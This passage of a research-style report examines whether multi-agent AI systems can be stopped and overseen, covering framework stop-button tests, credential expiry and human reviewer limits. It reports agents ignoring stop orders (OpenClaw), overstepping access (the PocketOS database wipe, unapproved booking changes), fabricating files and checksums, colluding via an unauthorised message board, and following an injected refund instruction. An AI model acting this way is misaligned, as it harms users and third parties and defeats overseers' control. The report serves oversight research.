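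Chen, Petukhov and Wang show how it can arise even among rational traders. Their model has two investors who disagree about a share's prospects, and trading stops if the price falls to (1 − α)S₀, where S₀ is the opening price and α the permitted fall. Without a breaker, the price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by wealth. If an optimist with 90% of the money values the share at $100 and a pessimist with the rest values it at $80, the price is about $98.

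But the optimist has borrowed money to buy more shares. He can't sell during a halt, however bad the news, so he must pay off the loan before trading stops. The pessimist is the only possible buyer, and he pays $80. Both can foresee this, so the optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, the price swings more widely, and a halt becomes more likely. The effect is stronger when the pessimist has little money, because the price without a breaker is then further above his valuation.

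This early model assumes a market that otherwise works perfectly, so a halt has little to improve. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) find that a circuit breaker tends to leave investors better off if they trade mainly on irrational speculation, and worse off if they trade mainly to share risk.

The evidence from real markets is divided. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Support is stronger for shares than for futures. One study of the 1997 halt found that buyers withdrew their orders in the nine minutes before it. Chen and colleagues studied S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading rose as the index neared a threshold.

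A market that is falling sharply is volatile anyway, though, and most of the studies lack a good estimate of what would have happened without the breaker. The survey describes work by Brogaard and Roshak, who compared US shares with and without limits and found that traders became more cautious near the limit. Research by WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found the same caution before the halts of March 2020.

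The design of the breaker may explain part of the disagreement. China's thresholds were tight for a volatile market, and the second one locked traders in until the next day, so they had good reason to rush to trade before it triggered. A 15-minute halt at 7% gives them less reason to rush. Chen advises regulators to set thresholds in proportion to normal volatility and to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, as Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen saw no obvious signs of that in March 2020 and suspects the market would have been fine without the halts.

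### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

AI agents could also produce a magnet effect. A purchasing agent that has a target for filling orders and can see a shared budget shrinking has a reason to order before the money runs out. This is a guess based on how traders behave, and today's agents may not do the same. An operator can check by watching whether activity speeds up near the limit.

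Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring from agents so that they can't game it. This conflicts with telling a blocked agent which limit it has hit. A compromise is to tell an agent why a single action was refused but hide the group's total and the level at which everything stops.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang also warn that if a breaker changes behaviour, records from before its introduction will understate how often it trips. An operator who has estimated the rate of false trips from old logs should therefore measure it again once the breaker is on.

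Two other features of stock markets have no close equivalent among agents. An exchange can watch a single number, the S&P 500, which software recalculates every second. Agents that send e-mails, edit files and pay invoices produce no common price, so an operator has to combine several imperfect signals. Every order must also pass through an exchange. A gateway can be a similar checkpoint for one company's agents, but agents from different companies often meet on the open internet, where nobody can halt them all.

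The comparison between stock markets and multi-agent AI systems is weakest at reopening. During a market halt, orders collect, and an auction then matches them at a new price. Exchanges can sometimes cancel trades that went through despite the halt, as the options exchanges did with about 5,000 in March 2020. Restarting still takes practice. While preparing a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening on the day after a 20% fall.

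A 15-minute trading halt helps a market because people use it to read the news and change their minds. Unlike markets, agents have no auction to restart them, and pausing a faulty agent helps only if somebody uses the time to find the mistake.

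## When a person orders a stop, do all the agents stop?

Pausing a group of agents helps only if all of them pause. Tests of the software that runs agents show that some work can continue after a person orders a stop, often without any sign on the screen. The cause is usually unrelated to how the model behaves.

The table orders the forms of human override from the weakest, which depend on the agent's cooperation, to the strongest, which hardly depend on it. Rollback comes last because it is the only form that addresses what the agents have already done.

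| Form of override | What it acts on | What can carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Message asking the agent to stop | The text the model reads | Everything, if the model doesn't comply |
| Approval gate | One proposed action | Actions that don't wait for the gate |
| Pause | The start of further steps | The step already under way |
| Cancellation | The whole run | Commands already running, and sub-agents the order doesn't reach |
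| Withdrawal of credentials | Access to accounts and tools | Work that needs no login or uses another one |
| Cutting the network | Traffic in and out | Changes on the agent's own machine, and jobs an outside service has already accepted |
| Rollback | Changes already made | Effects that nobody can reverse |

### Asking an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her e-mail inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary to keep it short enough for the model to read. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting e-mails in bulk.

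Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account with a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records her repeated orders to stop.

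Yue's approval rule and her stop order were both only text. Compaction removed the rule, and no software enforced the order. Her account doesn't explain why the model didn't act on her stop messages, but they may have waited in a queue while the agent worked through its commands. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds a model, describes a more reliable design, in which a stop is a separate kind of request that identifies its sender and is handled before anything else in the queue.

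False notes can also undermine a correction to a group of agents, because the correction appears once in the chat but the agents see the notes every time they read their memory. The AI Village agents that kept searching for an invented contact list had saved it in the notes they carried from one day to the next. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the project's own timeline, o3 even reported checksums for files that didn't exist. Ten days later, one of the organisers wrote to correct a similar belief about lost sign-up responses. He thought one agent had made it up and the others had then saved it to memory.

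According to the timeline, which a model summarised, the search took "hours", but Reid and colleagues counted four days. Willison notes that the agents run for only some hours each day, so both may be right.

Another agent in the village, Gemini, kept getting stuck in long computer sessions. When told to stop, it sent more than 40 messages in a row saying it would stop, until the organiser intervened by hand. But messages sometimes work. When the organiser told the agents to give up on venues and pick a public park, they chose one and held their event there. Newer models probably obey such messages more often, but the model still decides whether to obey.

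### What a stop button should guarantee

Most operators don't write their own controls. They use a framework, a ready-made toolkit for building and running agents, which comes with functions for approval, cancellation and time limits. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those functions do what their names suggest. He sets out the guarantee an operator would expect in four clauses, which he calls the barrier contract:

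- **Approval:** no action that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the person's decision.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **Resumption:** when the run resumes, no action takes effect a second time.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the software has reported a stop, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for example when it hands an e-mail over for delivery. A tool can keep computing after a stop without breaking the contract, as long as it changes nothing outside itself. The contract also doesn't require anyone to approve or reject an action, so an action may wait for approval forever.

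No framework has a written guarantee of all this. Khan infers the guarantee from function names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the whole graph of steps, not one branch. He leaves it to the developers to say whether a gap is a bug or a design choice, but the result is the same for the operator who clicks "reject".

Khan tested six frameworks: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after the tool has run, so it has no approval gate before an action.

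The tests used no language model, which would have added randomness to a question about the framework alone. Each test was a small program in which ordinary functions replaced the agent's steps and each "action" only added a line to a log. Before running a test, Khan defined what would count as a violation, such as a line that appears while the run is waiting for approval. The tests show that a failure exists and how it happens, but not how often operators will encounter it.

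| Framework | Action runs beside a pause | Action repeats on resume | Action survives cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | No result | Yes | No, but see below |

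### Four ways to get past a stop

The most serious failure occurs when an agent does two things in the same step. Suppose the online shop's agent decides to refund a customer and e-mail them that the money is on its way. The refund needs approval, so the framework pauses that branch and asks an employee. Meanwhile, the other branch sends the e-mail. If the employee rejects the refund, the customer has already been promised the money. Khan calls this a sibling leak, and it occurred in every framework that has an approval gate.

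In a test of 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one gate, all 577 actions in the same step as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the gate's answer did, nor did any of the 331 that ran on a parallel branch in a later step. Operators using LangGraph can therefore keep a risky action from taking effect during the pause by making it wait for the gate's answer.

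The second failure, repetition, happens because LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning when it resumes. If that step charges a card and then asks for approval, a "yes" leads to a second charge. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. Three of the other frameworks avoid the problem by keeping a record of completed work.

A slow tool keeps running after cancellation when the framework has handed it to a separate thread, a line of execution that runs alongside the main program. The main program receives the cancellation and reports that the run has stopped, but the thread finishes its job. This happened in all five Python frameworks. In three of them, Khan also tried a tool that Python can interrupt, and cancellation worked. In JavaScript, even that kind of tool kept running. The stop button looks the same in every case, so an operator can't tell from the screen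 which kind of tool is running.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found the same thing in its own software. When the tester interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately returned "aborted before completion". In all three trials, the command still ran to the end and made its change, and the program then exited with a success code.

The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's own timeout, and the action took effect after the software had reported the timeout. CrewAI told the operator about the timeout only after the work was finished and the action had taken effect. OpenAI's toolkit doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt, so the developer has to deal with the problem beforehand. Because the frameworks differ so much, Khan concludes that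 these failures are avoidable.

He ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a program can survive a crash. Temporal prevented repeated actions but not the sibling leak, and its documentation doesn't suggest that it would.

### One leak, step by step

Khan built a two-branch LangGraph program to show that a leaked action can leave the system. One branch asked for approval and the other sent a request to a web server. A script rejected the action about half a second later.

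| Time before the rejection | Framework alone | With an external gate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 milliseconds | The run pauses, and the web request reaches the server | The run pauses, and the gate holds the web request |
| 511 to 1 milliseconds | The run shows as waiting for a decision | The run shows as waiting for a decision |
| 0 | The rejection arrives too late to prevent anything | The gate refuses the request, and the server receives nothing |

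A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the action finishes before the framework returns control to any program that could deliver the decision. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action finished in all 20 trials at each setting.

### How often it happens with real models

A sibling leak can occur only when a model requests a risky action and something else in the same turn. Khan gave several models ten tasks written to make this possible. GPT-4o made such combined requests in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, while DeepSeek's model never did when Khan ran it through DeepSeek's own service.

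He then ran four models in LangGraph on the three tasks that had triggered the pattern most often, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action took effect while the program was waiting for approval: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model produced the pattern.

Khan chose the tasks behind the figure of 215 because they provoke the pattern, and he built the program so that the request for approval sat on one branch and the risky action on the other. The figure is therefore not a failure rate for ordinary use. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that other researchers wrote, the models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 turns that included an action needing approval combined it with a harmless lookup.

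However, GPT-4o requested two risky actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns, though Claude never did. This is the more dangerous combination, as the refund and the e-mail show. How often it occurs depends heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. About 39% of τ-bench's retail tasks need at least two actions that change something. GPT-4o is an old model and a newer one may behave differently, but the frameworks leave the operator dependent on how the model behaves.

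An attacker can also cause this pattern. Khan planted a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o followed it in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went out during the pause meant to prevent it.

There is less evidence from everyday use. Khan found 13 public reports from other developers of stop functions that failed, including one of a handler that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None describes an action that ran while somebody was deciding on another. Such cases may be rare, or operators who reject an action may not usually check whether it happened anyway.

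### A gate that every action must pass

A framework could prevent the leak by making every other action in the step wait, but then agents would lose the speed of working in parallel. Otherwise, something has to check each action at the moment it would take effect. Khan puts that check in SoundGate, a program outside the framework.

Before a tool does anything in the outside world, it submits the action to the gate, with the name of the run and a label for the action, such as "refund for order 1182". The gate refuses the action if somebody has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the gate has already released the same action once. Otherwise, the gate holds the action until a person decides if it needs approval, and releases it if it doesn't. The framework can still let an action get ahead of the pause, but the action now waits at the gate.

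With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate added about a millisecond to each action and refused no legitimate actions on τ-bench. Random testing of an early version showed that an agent could get a held action released by resubmitting it with the approval requirement switched off, and Khan fixed this.

The gate only holds actions that the operator has marked as needing approval. In the shop, somebody has to realise that the e-mail about the refund needs approval as well as the refund. Marking every e-mail would be safer in theory, but it would soon tire the reviewers. The gate also can't match a repeated action to the original if the software gives the action a new label on each attempt.

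The guarantee holds only if every side effect passes through the gate. If a developer adds a tool and forgets to connect it, the tool bypasses the gate and nothing looks wrong. Khan therefore recommends having the operating system enforce the condition. If the tools' processes can reach only the gate's network address, an unconnected tool produces an error the first time it runs, and the developer notices. This doesn't cover changes to shared files or memory, which need separate restrictions. The tools also have to refuse to act if the gate breaks down, so the operator must accept an occasional standstill.

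### Agents that outlive the one that started them

In a multi-agent system, a stop has to reach the main agent, its sub-agents, and any agents those sub-agents have started. An orphaned agent is one that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. It may still have working logins and an unfinished task, even though no agent is waiting for its result.

In some of the public reports that Khan collected, a user's cancellation did not reach the deepest active agent. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, compares the available stop functions. CrewAI has time and step limits but no stop command. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, can cancel a run, but uninterruptible tools finish first. A2A, a protocol that lets agents pass tasks to agents run by other companies, lets an operator cancel tasks only one by one, and according to the protocol's description,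 "success is not guaranteed" for even a single cancellation.

When agents relay a stop order down a chain, each added link makes it less likely that all of them stop. Suppose an orchestrator directs five sub-agents, each of which has started four more, and every agent passes the order to those below it. If each of the 25 links works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that every agent stops is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, and on average about two agents keep running.

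The order in which agents stop also matters. An operator who stops the orchestrator first may lose the only list of its sub-agents. If the sub-agents stop first, the orchestrator may treat them as crashed and start replacements. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a related fault, in which the software treated a stop during a retry as a failure. The paper recommends sending the model separate messages for an action that did not run, one that did not finish and one that another agent stopped, because without an explanation the model has to guess what happened. In one of the paper's test cases, a stop closed an open approval request, and the software wrongly reported to the model that a person had refused the action.

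It is safer to block the creation of new agents first, then stop every existing agent using a list kept outside the agents, and finally check the list for any that are still running. Even this takes time. In a stress test of *Airlock*'s own containment system with 63 agents, between 9 and 59 contaminated actions still took effect after the alert, depending on how the agents were spread out.

### Taking away access

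One way to stop agents that the operator can't find is to give every agent permissions that expire. Each agent receives a login that works for, say, five minutes, and then has to get a new one from a central service. To stop the group, the operator tells the service to issue no more logins. Every agent then loses its access within five minutes, including orphaned agents that nobody knows about, and none of them has to receive or obey an order.

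In the worst case, an agent keeps working after the stop order until its login expires. The shop's runaway agent, which pays ten $40 refunds a minute, could pay out another $2,000 on a five-minute login and $24,000 on a one-hour login. But with shorter logins, a breakdown of the central service halts every healthy agent within minutes.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach in interim advice of 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and that formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wants each agent to have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. Separate identities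 let an operator cut off one agent without affecting the people or programs that would otherwise share its login. The NCSC also suggests that a relay program add the credentials to an agent's requests, so that the agent never holds them. The operator can then cut off access at the relay immediately, without waiting for the credentials to expire.

Withdrawing an agent's own credentials doesn't stop it if it has found others. At the start-up PocketOS, an agent trying to fix an apparent configuration problem found a login with far too many rights in an unrelated file. According to Vallas in *Containing AI agents of chaos*, it used this login to wipe the company's customer database and the backups in nine seconds. Vallas works for a company that sells equipment for physically disconnecting systems, and argues that software alone can't contain agents. But a person would also have struggled to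 press a physical switch within nine seconds. A login with fewer rights would have prevented the deletion.

Cutting an agent's network access is blunter and doesn't require knowing which credentials the agent has. The NCSC advises organisations to ensure they can always "pull the plug" immediately, which may mean quickly restricting the agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model, as well as ending its process. An agent that loses its model can't plan another step, but a command that is already running continues. Cutting the network stops that command from reaching anything outside, though it can still change files on its own machine.

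The agency's other advice closely fits the OpenClaw case. It warns that an agent may lose important constraints when software compresses its context, and suggests repeating critical instructions. It also tells organisations not to rely on prompts alone. Those starting out may want to run agents only during office hours, when somebody is there to stop them, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved reliable.

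### Stopping without making things worse

Disconnecting an agent at the wrong moment can itself cause damage. If the insurer's payment agent loses its connection partway through a batch of transfers, it may have sent the last transfer without receiving the confirmation. If the operator then restarts the batch from the beginning, some customers get paid twice.

A safe state therefore needs planning, and it differs between systems. The payment agent could finish the transfer in progress, start no more, and record the last one confirmed. The shop's refund agent could queue new requests for employees. Planning is harder for an agent that screens payments for fraud. If it stops, either every payment goes through unchecked or none goes through, and somebody has to choose which beforehand.

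People also need to inspect the system after a stop. Some users in Khan's collection reported that cancelled runs lost unsaved progress. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, one program stopped correctly but crashed on exit and skipped its end-of-session tasks. If those tasks include saving a log, the operator loses the record of the stopped run. The NCSC recommends logs that nobody can alter, covering both the agent's transcript and the network traffic around it. The traffic log survives even if the agent's software crashes.

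### What rollback can't undo

Rollback in agent frameworks usually means returning the agents to a saved earlier point. This restores their notes and their place in the task, but it doesn't reverse actions such as payments. According to *Airlock*, recovery in these frameworks runs the later steps again and doesn't contain effects already under way. CrewAI's replay function, for example, repeats every task after the chosen point, so if one of those tasks sends an invoice, the customer gets a second one.

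Undoing changes in the outside world needs a separate method for each kind of action. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, unless the agent could also reach the backup, as it could at PocketOS. Reversing a payment requires a second payment in the other direction, and the recipient may have to agree. An operator can't undo an e-mail that somebody has read and can only apologize for it.

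Sometimes an agent harms someone who has no connection to it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a case that ABC News reported in August. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and it made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse this. The user could have stopped the assistant at any time, but the customer who lost a place had no way to stop it and may not have known that an agent was involved.

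*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency in their planning until standards mature, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. An operator can often make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. Mail software can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a database can mark records as deleted for a month before it erases them. Someone who orders a stop during the delay can still cancel the messages or restore the records. Delays don't suit urgent actions, such as blocking a stolen card.

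### Practising the stop

A stop button can indicate success while agents keep working, so an operator has to test it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any system and have stopped all activity. It also proposes that agents get no access until they pass, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

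The drill has to involve the whole team of agents. The article points to internal security tests at OpenAI in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Drills on one agent at a time would not have revealed connections that the operator didn't know existed. (Agents that actively work around a stop are a further problem, which a drill with well-behaved agents doesn't test.)

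The failures that Khan and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found suggest how to run the drill. It should begin while a slow command is running, an approval request is open, one agent is waiting to retry and a sub-agent has just started another. The testers should then look for new activity in the systems the agents act on, such as the bank account or the mail server, because the agents' own software may report a stop that hasn't happened. They should keep looking for longer than the slowest command or the longest-lived login could last. Then they should restart the agents and check that no action happens twice.

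One successful drill is weak evidence that a stop works reliably. A stop test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* failed once in ten runs, and nobody found the cause. If a stop fails one time in ten, a single drill has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and it takes 22 drills to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Few organisations will halt their real agents that often, so most drills will have to run on a copy of the system, with test accounts instead of real money.

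## Can human overseers notice trouble and act in time?

An emergency stop that works in every drill still has no effect until someone activates it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video of an escalator accident at a station near Boston early on 27 February 2026. A man fell at the bottom, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

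The hazard was in plain view, and anybody could have pressed the button without asking permission. A person who supervises AI agents has a harder job. They have to notice that something may be wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act in time.

### Where reviewers miss an error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people through these steps as each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the instructions warned that passing the checks proved little. One program, for example, was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero.

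| How far the participant got | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, bringing the total to 28 (39%). The biggest drop was between the first two rows. Participants did check, but often in a general way, such as asking the agent to review its own work. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. Those who recognised an error usually fixed it.

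Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, so asking a reviewer "Are you sure?" would add little. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught the error, though some of that time presumably went into fixing it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

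The 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Reviewers did about as badly in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked three AI agents' ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. People also miss many errors when they review other people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 scientific peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

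### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this problem in people who supervise automated factories and aircraft, decades before AI agents existed. Experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

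Operators who no longer run a plant by hand also get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The same could happen with the insurer's claims handlers. Today's handlers learned to price a damaged ceiling by doing it, but someone who joins after the agents take over may only ever have approved prices set by other people or by an agent.

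A person who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who answers an alert about a group of agents gets no such preparation.

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguish two ways people misjudge a machine. They may rely on it too much and stop checking it, or they may neglect it, usually because it has given too many false alarms. Overreliance is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. AI agents that ask for permission also cause approval fatigue, where people who get enough requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.

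### What people approve

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

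To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human approval for every command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

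Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had none of their own projects at stake and might have been more careful if they had. On the other hand, the commands were obviously dangerous, and subtler ones would be harder to spot. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier test, the classifier itself missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The company still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

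Many users had stopped approving individual commands before the default changed. An Anthropic study from February 2026, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they step in at the right moments.

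*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that approval fatigue could also affect how agents behave. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of good work and trains the next model on those approvals, tired reviewers reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out awkward details. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

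### Two reviewers for forty agents

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, or 1,200 in total. If 2% of those actions need human review and each review takes five minutes, the 24 reviews an hour will occupy two people full time.

Two reviewers whose capacity exactly matches the average rate of requests will still fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly and a reviewer who is idle for ten minutes can't save that time for the next rush. By the end of an eight-hour day, a dozen or so requests will typically be waiting, and a new one will wait about half an hour. A third reviewer cuts the average wait to a little over two minutes, according to the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and variable review times. The three reviewers are then busy only two-thirds of the time, and a manager may see the remaining third as waste.

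Now the company doubles its agents to eighty. The two reviewers receive 48 requests an hour but can complete only 24 between them. After eight hours, 192 actions are waiting, which is another full day's work for both reviewers.

The reviewers could also keep up by spending two and a half minutes on each request. The queue would stay short, so oversight saturation can go unnoticed until a serious error gets through. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tracking how long reviewers spend on each decision as well as how long requests wait.

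Reviewers also have to find rare harmful actions among many false alarms. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and the review rule flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1.9% of the rest. With the original forty agents, this again gives 24 reviews an hour, only about one of them for a harmful action. A perfect reviewer would approve about 96% of the requests, so a high approval rate is not enough to tell a perfect reviewer from one who approves everything. Parasuraman and Riley blame this kind of false alarm on designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

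Reviewers can also miss harmful actions that the selection rule sends them. If they catch 44%, as the experts in *EduPanel* did with planted errors, the company stops 0.90 × 0.44, or about 40%, of all harmful actions. Better reviewing would help far more than a better selection rule, because even a perfect rule would only raise the figure to 44%.

### Giving people fewer decisions

The most direct remedy is to send people only the actions that need them. Reid and colleagues suggest that software handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have a large effect. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it examined appeared irreversible. At that rate, the forty agents would need about ten reviews an hour, which one person could handle, and two reviewers could handle eighty agents with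 some time to spare.

The risk then is that actions are sorted wrongly. A price change on a website is reversible, but customers may buy at the wrong price before anybody changes it back. Permission is also hard to judge automatically. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had missed and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

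Groups of agents make this worse because, to a classifier that monitors a sub-agent, the orchestrator's instruction looks like a request from the user, so every task appears to be authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator delegates a task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's request. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator.

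Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to ask users to approve plans instead of single commands. Users scrutinise plans more and reject 39% of them, although some of those rejections may only reflect a preference for a different approach. But an agent may depart from its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan. Software would have to check each action against the approved plan and ask the user again when an action departs from it.

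A load limit protects the reviewers even if the sorting is poor. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum number of reviews per person. When requests exceed it, the operator would slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the company with eighty agents holds requests at 24 an hour, the agents have to run at half speed. Eighty agents then produce no more than forty would at full speed, unless the company hires reviewers or finds a safe way to review a smaller share of actions. Whoever paid for the other forty won't welcome this, so there will be pressure to raise the limit.

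A load limit reliably prevents a backlog, but it may not improve decisions much. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, which supports limits and regular breaks. But even early in a session, they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An operator can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. The software adds a known bad action to the queue, records the reviewer's decision, and blocks the action whatever the decision was. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. A reviewer judges a past case with plenty of time, and the operator compares the result with what people catch under a normal workload. If reviewers find an error only when they have time, the operator needs more reviewers or fewer requests. If they miss it either way, they need more expertise or better information.

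Tests with planted errors produce results slowly. A reviewer who handles 12 requests an hour sees about a hundred in a working day, so if one in a hundred is a planted error, collecting 20 results takes about a month. A reviewer who catches 9 of the 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 26% and 66%. The tests therefore measure a whole team's catch rate much more precisely than any one member's.

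Bainbridge objected early on to this kind of remedy, arguing that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often to keep them alert. Planted errors can avoid some of this distrust if the operator tells reviewers that tests occur and reveals each one soon afterwards, so that nobody blames the agents.

Planted errors may not keep people alert for long, either. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who had just seen an obvious failure caught the hidden error in the next task 12 of 24 times. When one correct task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that planted errors are better for measuring alertness than for maintaining it.

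The measurement can cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it amounts to workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff. Reviewers whose pay depends on their score have a reason to look for anything that resembles a test.

### Clearer records and summaries

A reviewer who has to reconstruct a decision from several agents' logs may spend all the available time finding the relevant entry. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a readable record of each handoff that states the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the task and the relevant context. They also suggest tools that search, group and summarise the logs. An operator can test these records and tools by giving reviewers a finished piece of work and asking them to explain what happened and where somebody could have stepped in.

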